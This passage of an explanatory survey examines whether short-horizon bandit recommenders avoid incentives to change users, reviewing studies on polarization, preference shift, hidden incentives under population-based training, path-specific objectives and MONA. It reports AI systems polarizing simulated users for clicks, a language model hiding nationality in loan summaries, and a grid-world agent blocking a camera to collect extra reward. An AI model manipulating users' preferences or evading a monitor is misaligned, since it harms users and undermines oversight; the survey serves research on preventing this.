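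If new readers click on the partisan article with probability 0.35 instead of 0.20, the bandit shows it on the first visit because 0.35 is higher than 0.30. This changes every reader just as the planner would, even though the bandit would make the same choice if the article had no lasting effect. The bandits in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues narrowed a user's interests in the same way, by showing whatever got clicks.

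### Clickbait

A short horizon can also make things worse. Suppose the alternative to the balanced article is clickbait, which gets 0.50 expected clicks now but disappoints the reader so much that she clicks on anything shown later with probability only 0.10. The bandit shows the clickbait because 0.50 is more than the balanced article's 0.30. For a planner, the clickbait is worth 0.50 + 0.10γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the balanced article's 0.30/(1 − γ) for any γ above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, showing the clickbait would get the site 1.4 expected discounted clicks instead of 3.0.

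The table compares the case where the only alternative to the balanced article is the partisan article (0.20 at first, 0.60 later) with the case where the only alternative is the clickbait.

| Discount factor γ | Partisan article | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Not shown | Shown |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Shown | Shown |
| Above 0.5 | Shown | Not shown |

Whatever discount factor an engineer chooses, the system will show readers at least one of the partisan article and the clickbait. Shortening the horizon to protect readers from the partisan article exposes them to the clickbait, and lengthening it does the opposite.

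### Changing readers by accident

A bandit also has to explore, and exploring can change a reader too. Suppose the site in the example where the partisan article starts at 0.20 uses ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. It picks between the two articles at random on 10% of visits, so it shows an unchanged reader the partisan one on 5% of them. The chance that she has not seen it after 50 visits is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The other 92% of readers have changed, although the site never rated the partisan article the better choice for any of them. With ε = 0.01, about 22% would have changed.

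If the context the site observes reveals which readers have changed, the bandit learns that those readers like partisan articles and shows them one on 95% of visits. New readers still get mostly balanced articles.

If the context doesn't reveal which readers have changed, the bandit treats all readers alike. Once a share m of them has changed, the average click rate on partisan articles is 0.20 + 0.40m, which passes 0.30 when m passes 25%. For a group of readers who all join at once, that takes about six visits each. If the bandit's estimates keep up with current click rates, it will then show partisan articles to everyone, including readers it hasn't changed yet. This is the same policy the planner follows, although the bandit never credits an article for its later effects.

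### A simulation in which a planner polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learner that plans would discover such a strategy by trial and error. Their recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to one simulated user. Each recommendation was from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action in every state.

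The recommender trained on five users. The "strong left" user clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.40 and on anything else with probability 0.10. The others were a moderate left-winger, a centrist and two right-wingers who mirrored the left-wing pair. Showing a left-wing user right-wing content made her more likely to click on left-wing content later, up to a probability of 0.75, and right-wing users reacted the same way to left-wing content. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this much simplified rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

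They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Under the rule, it could not polarize the centrist, and it mostly showed her centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training set, and repeated training runs led to much the same policy.

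The second quarter is the best evidence of planning. The recommender had already identified the user by then, so showing her articles she was unlikely to click was useful mainly for its effect on her.

The study gives less evidence about what a bandit would have done. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a random one and a bandit-like one, which chose at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck to the source with the highest average so far. Neither baseline is the same Q-learner with γ set to 0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

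The bandit-like recommender earned about as much reward as the planner. This may be partly because its ten random choices included three or so articles from the opposing side, which would have polarized the user a little. The harmful policy that Q-learning settled on also had only a small advantage. A strong-left user who saw only left-wing articles and never changed would click on 12 of 30. Polarizing the user first would bring perhaps 3 clicks from the first 15 articles and at most 11.25 from the last 15.

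### A simulation with a short-sighted comparison

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with and without planning in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used the same algorithm to train a myopic recommender, which counted only engagement at the current step, and a long-run recommender, which also counted later engagement.

The simulation represented a user's preferences as a direction, measured in degrees, and her engagement with an item as how closely the item matched that direction. Users' preferences started near 130° and drifted toward ones that the users expected the recommender to serve well. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users after moving their preferences there.

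The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time (the engagement score), her initial preferences, and her "natural" preferences, which they defined as those she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. If a recommender does well on engagement and badly on the other two, the user likes what she gets only because the recommender has changed her preferences.

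| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% and lowered both other scores below zero. The long-run recommender moved users' preferences away from where they had started and concentrated them in one small region. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but much less strongly. In this simulation, a one-step objective reduced the shift in preferences but didn't eliminate it.

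The penalized recommenders had a different objective, which added the initial-preference and natural-preference scores to engagement with equal weight. With that objective, the planner protected users' preferences better than the myopic recommender did. Looking ahead helps a recommender avoid changing users' preferences if its objective rewards avoiding such changes.

A real site can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also showed how to estimate them from records of what users saw and chose:

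1. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Theirs made a user exponentially more likely to pick an item the better it matched her preferences.
2. Train a neural network to read a user's history and output a distribution over her next preferences. The training data are her actual choices, which the network's output and the rule together have to predict.
3. To test a new recommender, let it choose the next list of items, draw a simulated choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat.

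They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and used it in place of real users to train new long-run recommenders. On the simulation's true users, the penalized recommender had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network predicted 7.17 for the unpenalized one, so it underestimated the harm by a wide margin but still ranked the two correctly.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The penalized recommenders learned to raise the same sum used to judge them, so their good scores are unsurprising. The penalty also reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, and it applies to any change that a random recommender wouldn't have caused, including changes a user might welcome. Most importantly, Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which a recommender could increase its reward by shifting users' preferences, and they warn that not all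 real settings have this property.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A simulation's results depend on the numbers someone puts into it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that requires knowing only which variables affect which others. A causal influence diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for every other variable, with arrows from causes to effects. It shows which variables a learner could have an incentive to observe or control.

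Everitt and others later made the idea of control precise. A learner has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if its expected reward would be different had the variable taken the value that another action would have given it. In a diagram with one decision, this incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward the learner maximizes.

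In the news example, one arrow leads from today's article to today's click. A longer chain leads from today's article to the reader's leaning tomorrow, and then to tomorrow's click. A planner maximizes both clicks, so it can have an incentive to control her leaning. A bandit choosing today's article isn't rewarded for tomorrow's click, so her leaning tomorrow doesn't affect anything it maximizes. This argument supports Gilbert and colleagues more strongly than the arithmetic did, because it holds for any click rates.

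The diagram also shows a gap in their argument. A horizon of 1 excludes only the causal chains that pass through a later round. If an alarming headline frightens a reader into clicking, the whole chain lies within one round, and a bandit's objective rewards it. Clickbait works in the same way, by creating a false expectation about the article. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier papers with examples of influence incentives at a horizon of one step. If a misleading headline counts as manipulation, bandits do optimize for this kind of manipulation.

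A recommender can have an incentive to change people's opinions even if it never measures them. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. The site has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that the site can't see, with an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests. Those interests affect later clicks, so a planner that learns only from clicks can have an incentive to change them.

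Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a test of whether a recommender "exploits" this opportunity. It does if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. By this definition, the bandit that lumps its readers together exploits its influence, because it would have kept showing balanced articles if nobody had changed. That result is odd, since the bandit has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's later leaning. A recommender can meet the definition without planning, because the test requires only that its influence has altered its policy.

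### Cutting only some of the paths

A one-step objective ignores every effect that an action has on reward through later visits, including harmless effects. If a site serves a reader well today, she may return tomorrow, but a bandit gets no credit for her return. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting the learner plan while excluding from its objective only the effects that the designer considers dangerous.

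"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores each action by its effect on reward through everything except the delicate part. To compute it, the designer picks a default action, predicts what state the delicate part would have been in after that action, and calculates the reward as if it were in that state. The prediction can come from simulating a policy the designer trusts or from a rule for how the delicate part normally changes. The simplest option is to assume that it stays as it is now.

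The simplest option is to compute the planner's score as if the reader's political leaning never changed, which solves the problem that no discount factor could. For a planner with γ = 0.9, the partisan article is then worth 0.20 clicks on every visit, so the planner shows the balanced one. The score still includes the loss of trust that follows clickbait, so the planner avoids the clickbait too.

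But the designer has to choose the right variables to hold fixed. If the calculation also holds the reader's trust fixed, clickbait appears to earn 0.50 forever and the planner shows it. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their own clickbait example, where a planner that scored everything by the user's initial preferences chose clickbait. A path-specific objective also doesn't help if the partisan article starts at 0.35, because that article is then the better choice even with the reader's leaning held fixed.

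Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a small puzzle in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can clear it by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary planner does this, but an agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person would still be there, so it takes the long way.

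Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They regard this as sensible adaptation. The same behavior is harder to welcome in a bandit that changes readers' tastes while exploring and then serves the new ones.

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. A puzzle box is stable because the right pressure opens it easily but random fumbling doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. They add that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove.

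A second experiment tested path-specific objectives in an unstable environment, a simulated recommender designed by Krueger and others in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, the objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

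The method is also difficult to apply. No experiment can measure a path-specific effect that spans more than one step, because the effect combines the result of one action with the state the reader would have been in after a different action. The designer therefore needs a simulator or strong assumptions about how readers change. Bandits have a practical advantage here because a one-step objective requires neither.

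### Three ways the horizon matters

Researchers had disagreed about how far ahead a system should optimize. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives to influence users. Others had found such incentives even with a one-step horizon, or had removed them by using a longer one. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues reconciled these findings by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes at least ten steps to teach someone a complicated idea, or to manipulate her into a new preference, a learner trained on shorter episodes can never be rewarded for completing the sequence. A deployed bandit can still go through all ten steps by chance, since it keeps serving the same reader, but its objective never credits the early steps for the result.

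A longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from influencing a user. In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one at 100. Over two rounds, influencing him yields −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three rounds, it yields 100 compared with 30, so it becomes the better choice.

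Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for cases where a person can change only once, the change is permanent, and the outcome of every action is certain. If the average reward per round after the change is higher than the best average without it, every policy that is optimal over a long enough horizon will change the person.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include losses that a shorter one leaves out, as happens with clickbait. The effects can also combine. In one example, influence yields −10 in each of the first two rounds, 9 in the third, and one less in each round after that, while doing nothing yields 1 per round. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who found this incentive at a horizon of 10 could remove it by shortening the horizon to 5 or lengthening it to 16, but either change might make some other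 kind of influence optimal. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

That conclusion is compatible with the one about diagrams, because the two papers define an incentive differently. Farquhar and colleagues say a learner has an incentive to change something only if the change is a means to reward. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under a system that does nothing, even if the difference is a side effect. By their definition, even an objective that rewards pure randomness creates such an incentive if random recommendations change people's preferences.

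### Incentive, effect and intent

The table applies both definitions to the earlier examples, treating the balanced article as doing nothing.

| Learner and article | Incentive to control her later state, as Farquhar and colleagues use the term | Influence incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it | Does the reader change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, partisan article at 0.20 | No | No | Only through exploration |
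| Bandit, partisan article at 0.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bandit, clickbait at 0.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with γ = 0.9, partisan article at 0.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrower definition is useful for predicting what happens as learners improve. As a planner improves, it gets better at finding ways to change readers that increase its reward, including ways no engineer has thought of. A better bandit finds articles that get more clicks now, and it changes readers only when the change happens to come with those clicks or with exploration. This is a safety advantage, and it is the part of Gilbert and colleagues' claim that holds up best.

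The broader definition is useful for predicting what happens to readers. If a bandit makes a reader more partisan, the effect on the reader is the same whether or not the change increases the bandit's reward. Carroll and colleagues chose their definition partly because the recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed that side effects can be substantial.

Farquhar and colleagues follow a philosophical account in which an agent intends an effect if it has an incentive to produce the effect and does produce it. By that standard, a bandit never intends to change a reader's later preferences, though the people who run it might. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied recommenders whose designers reward them for moving users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. A short horizon does not protect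 users when the reward is itself a change in them, as in the model by Nadkarni and colleagues.

None of these definitions separates changes that are bad for a person from changes that are not. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but is glad of it afterwards. A trainer with a one-step objective would not nudge her. The example has exactly the same numbers as the one with Bob and the conspiracy theories, yet many people would want the system to influence Diana and leave Bob alone.

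They compared eight possible objectives for people whose preferences change, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. One of the most cautious, which rules out the nudge in Diana's case, permits influence only if the person would be at least as well off as she would be without the system, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have.

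In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should take responsibility for the direction of that influence. They propose steering toward changes that people would endorse on reflection and that leave them more capable. This would allow the trainer to help Diana, but someone would have to decide which changes are good, and Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to avoid that decision.

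Gilbert and colleagues don't consider the one-step objective sufficient either. They recommend that designers who leave control feedback out of a model publish their reasons and a plan for monitoring the system's effects on users. The site with the partisan article would have to track the same readers over many visits, because an article's click rate on a single visit can't show whether it changes anyone.

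## When does a learner meant to be short-sighted plan anyway?

A bandit's objective doesn't reward it for changing a reader's later behavior, but engineers also shape the policy a site uses when they tune settings, compare trained models and keep whichever does best. If those choices favor systems that change their users, the site may end up with a policy that looks planned even though no learner in it plans. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small experiments to find out when this happens.

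Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's behavior changes the data it receives. It includes the self-induced concept drift described earlier, as well as changes in who visits a site. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. But a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

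Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, if some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive the rest away is present. That incentive stays hidden from a recommender whose training ignores how its choices affect who visits.

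In the causal diagrams, a bandit has no incentive to control a reader's later leaning, whereas Krueger and colleagues would say it has a hidden one. Their wording highlights that a change elsewhere in the training could reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

### A game against one's own last move

Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own move from the previous round, which it can't observe. It receives these rewards:

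| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, for an average of −1/2 per round. A planner with γ above 0.5 should cooperate every time, for an average of 0. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it gives up reward now to improve later rounds, like showing the partisan article that gets fewer clicks at first.

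Krueger and colleagues first trained learners with REINFORCE and γ = 0. Each learner had a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. They almost always passed by learning to defect. REINFORCE compares the rewards that follow different random draws of the current action. The current draw doesn't affect the previous move, so the benefit of having cooperated last time raises the average reward for both actions equally and cancels out in the comparison.

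The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how the learners themselves learn. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every T rounds it does the following:

1. Measure each learner's performance, here its reward in the last of the T rounds.
2. Replace the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%.
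3. Randomly change the settings of every learner a little, here its learning rate.

With large populations and short intervals between selections, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards were unchanged and each learner still used γ = 0. Shorter intervals mean more frequent selection, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that can be copied during selection.

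A second test replaced the game with a prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess is 0 for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error in the next round. Learners trained the ordinary way passed this test too, while those trained with population-based training and large populations often failed it.

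An earlier workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described meta-learning as creating the incentive. The 2020 wording fits the game better, since the payoff table includes the reward for cooperating with or without an outer loop.

### Why selection favors cooperators

One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer time scale than the learners do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T rounds. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as one would expect if the longer time scale was responsible.

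Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when its horizon was no longer than the learners'. The researchers' explanation is that a learner whose current policy is to cooperate probably cooperated last round too, so its current reward is likely to be higher. If a learner cooperates with a fixed probability p, its average reward per round is (p − 1)/2. That is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Selecting on a single round's reward therefore favors the more cooperative learner, although defecting would have earned either of them more in that round.

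Suppose five learners all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. Selection happens after every round, and when it replaces a learner's policy with another learner's, the copy of the environment that the replaced policy was acting in keeps its history. Krueger and colleagues work through the first two rounds, and the later rounds follow from the same rules.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection after the round |
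|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a copy of learner 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a copy of learner 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
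| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator |

Defecting earns more at first, so it spreads to one more learner. Once the defectors are playing against their own earlier defections, they earn less than the others, and selection removes them. By round 7, all five learners earn 0 again.

People who use population-based training to improve performance have complained that it is too short-sighted. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), for example, calls the "inherent greediness" of the method's intermediate selection a key weakness. Selecting whichever learners are ahead at each checkpoint is short-sighted compared with a whole training run, but it can still favor behavior that a one-round objective would not.

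### A bandit that fails without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also tested the correlation alone, using Q-learning with γ = 0, ε = 0.1 and no outer loop. Because the learner observes nothing before it acts, this amounts to an ε-greedy bandit that estimates each action's value by its average reward. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last move, so its record is mostly cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. When the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the learner defects several times in a row. It earns +1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after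 that, which lowers the average for defecting again.

In the cooperating runs, both averages settled near −0.07. The formula (p − 1)/2 gives that value when p, the cooperation rate, is 86%, which matches the rate the researchers observed.

This failure was less common than it looked from the five runs. Across 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated, and the researchers had given all 10 one artificial memory of defecting after defecting and set their previous move to "cooperate". Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. In the failing runs, cooperation lasted even when the researchers extended them from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

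The bandit in the earlier example that couldn't distinguish changed readers from unchanged ones made a similar mistake when it credited partisan articles with clicks that came from its own earlier choices. In the game, dividing each reward by the propensity of the chosen action should correct the error, because both actions would then be averaged over the same mix of previous moves. Defecting would have an average reward 1/2 higher, the same gap as in every row of the reward table.

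### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each round. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and it stopped the Q-learners from mostly cooperating in every run. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

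It did not work in a more elaborate simulation, the one researchers later borrowed to test path-specific objectives. This simulation models a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article she will click on and uses that prediction to choose the top article. Seeing that article makes users of her type more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the topic already interested them.

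The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, and population-based training copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. This selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

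A faster learner might change users more because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Learners trained with selection caused more change than the others above about 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection revealed. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that learners trained with selection caused more change because they reached high accuracy sooner, which left more time for changes to build up while they stayed there.

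The simulation is also weak evidence of how large any effect would be on a real site. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, and the results held only if user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

Adding context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. The paper's explanation is that the copies of the news site diverge, so a learner that moves between them keeps meeting audiences that need different recommendations.

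### What A/B tests select for

A company that repeatedly A/B tests different bandits on different users and keeps the best one is running an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran no A/B tests, so extending their simulation results to commercial practice is an inference, though the arithmetic is simple.

In the earlier example, a partisan article gets 0.20 expected clicks on a reader's first visit and 0.60 on each later visit, while a balanced article always gets 0.30. Suppose a company tests two bandits on readers who visit once a day for a week. One bandit has come to show mostly partisan articles and the other mostly balanced ones, perhaps because they started from different data. If, for simplicity, each shows only that kind, the first gets an average of 0.20 + 6 × 0.60 = 3.8 clicks per reader and the second gets 7 × 0.30 = 2.1. The company keeps the first bandit because the test counted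 the clicks that came from changing readers, even though neither bandit planned anything.

A company could apply context swapping by randomly choosing a bandit for each visit, so that both bandits serve every reader. Whether this helps depends on how the article affects the reader. Suppose another article also gets 0.20 clicks from new readers, but gives them a habit of clicking on anything they see later with probability 0.50. The table gives average clicks per visit for three kinds of test.

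| Test | Partisan against balanced | Habit-forming against balanced |
|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 0.20 against 0.30 | 0.20 against 0.30 |
| Same bandit all week | 0.54 against 0.30 | 0.46 against 0.30 |
| Random bandit on each visit | 0.49 against 0.30 | 0.41 against 0.44 |

Choosing at random on each visit removes the advantage of the habit-forming article, because the balanced article benefits equally from the habit. The partisan article keeps its advantage, because changed readers click more only on partisan articles. Swapping worked so well in the game because cooperation is like the habit, in that it raises the next reward by 1 whatever the next action is.

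The same reasoning applies to an engineer who adjusts a bandit's settings to raise monthly retention, the share of users still active after a month. But the engineer can select only among the policies those settings produce. Krueger and colleagues note that population-based training is more powerful than most meta-learning because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings. Choosing between fully trained models is closer to population-based training than tuning an exploration rate is.

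Either way, selection of this kind is a much weaker optimizer than a planner. A company that picks one of two versions every week makes only 52 choices a year, while a planner can use every click to improve its strategy. Selection also can't favor a way of changing readers unless one of the versions already uses it.

### Rewards that predict the future

A site can also reintroduce planning through the reward. Suppose it trains a model to predict how long a user will stay in the current session, and always recommends the item with the highest prediction. Formally the horizon is 1, because the system only compares one number per item, but each number includes the expected results of later recommendations.

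Carroll and colleagues use YouTube's 2016 recommender to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is truly myopic. They describe the recommender as myopically optimizing session watch time, but argue that repeated retraining turns such a system into full reinforcement learning. Training the model on logs from the current policy estimates the long-run value of each action under that policy. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value then improves the policy. Alternating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process, and with accurate enough predictions it converges on the policy that a planner would choose.

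For example, in a first session of three articles, the site predicts the total remaining clicks, and the context includes whether the reader has already seen a partisan article. The old policy almost always shows balanced articles, exploring just enough to provide data on partisan ones.

| Model trained on logs from | Prediction for partisan first | Prediction for balanced first | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
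| The old policy | 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.90 | Balanced |
| The first model's policy | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.40 | 0.90 | Partisan |

The first model predicts no benefit from changing a reader, because the old policy went back to showing balanced articles afterwards. But it learns to show partisan articles to readers who have already changed. The second model learns from logs in which changed readers get those articles, so it predicts 1.40 clicks and shows new readers the partisan article first. With the habit-forming article, even the first model would predict 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.20 clicks and show it, since that article's benefit doesn't depend on which articles follow it.

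By this argument, a retrained recommender's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the metrics it optimizes. Carroll and colleagues add that long-term predictions are hard to get right, that users and content also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and that real sites often filter or reorder recommendations to add variety. How much these complications limit a system's influence on its users was an open question when they wrote.

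Rewarding a learner based on a forecast of later results doesn't have to restore planning if the forecast comes from an overseer instead of from observed outcomes. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an overseer judges how useful each action will be later, and the learner maximizes only its immediate reward plus that judgment. The overseer must not base the judgment on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this method at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). A news site might use it by having editors rate articles by how well they expect them to serve readers over time. An article would then get no credit for making readers partisan unless the editors thought that was good for them.

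One of their experiments shows why the source matters. A language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording. The model did not learn this when the researchers rewarded each step separately.

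They then scored each rewrite by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The hidden signal reappeared in how favorable the summary sounded, even though the optimization was still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing the approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the most dependent end, the overseer observes the full result and repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would do, which removes the benefit of myopic optimization entirely. A retention model that a site keeps retraining on its own logs belongs near that end, though this comparison with recommenders is an inference.

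Another of their experiments used a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzed the results that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of episodes, while the learner with perfect approval never did.

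Heath also ran new trials in which a trained model supplied the approval, as it would have to in most real systems. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent had barely learned to do anything.

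## Which deployed recommenders are bandits, and why do some plan further ahead?

Most large recommenders are supervised models that predict a user's immediate response to each item and rank the items by those predictions. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) described practical recommenders as largely myopic. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that full reinforcement learning was still scarce at web scale.

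One site can also mix methods. When Ie and colleagues wrote their paper, YouTube chose from about a hundred million videos in two steps. A candidate generator picked a few hundred that suited the viewer, and a ranker put them in order. A bandit can handle one step while a planner or a plain supervised model handles the other, so "YouTube's algorithm" need not have a single planning horizon.

### Ranking by weighted predictions

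A typical ranker predicts several responses and adds them up with weights that engineers choose. Facebook used to filter its notifications this way, according to Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*. The score had the form

score = w₁ × P(event 1) + w₂ × P(event 2) + …

Suppose clicks have a weight of 1 and likes a weight of 5. A video with a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a like then scores 0.20, which beats the 0.175 of a video with chances of 15% and 0.5%. Choosing the weights is hard. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, says the company's platform has hundreds of competing goals and that manual tuning is inaccurate and not personalized.

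If this ranker predicts only immediate responses, it has a horizon of 1, like a contextual bandit, though the two differ in exploration. A ranker that always shows its top-scoring items and retrains on the results is a greedy learner, so Gilbert and colleagues' conclusion about planning applies to it as much as to a bandit.

### Where companies use bandits

Since the Yahoo experiment, companies have mostly described bandits that do a narrow job, often one with few options or little data. *Online Matching* (2023) presents a Google system that used a variant of LinUCB to find good new videos on YouTube, for which a supervised ranker has few clicks to learn from. Many machines can share the work of updating the variant, so it can serve billions of users. Live experiments showed significant gains in YouTube's main metrics.

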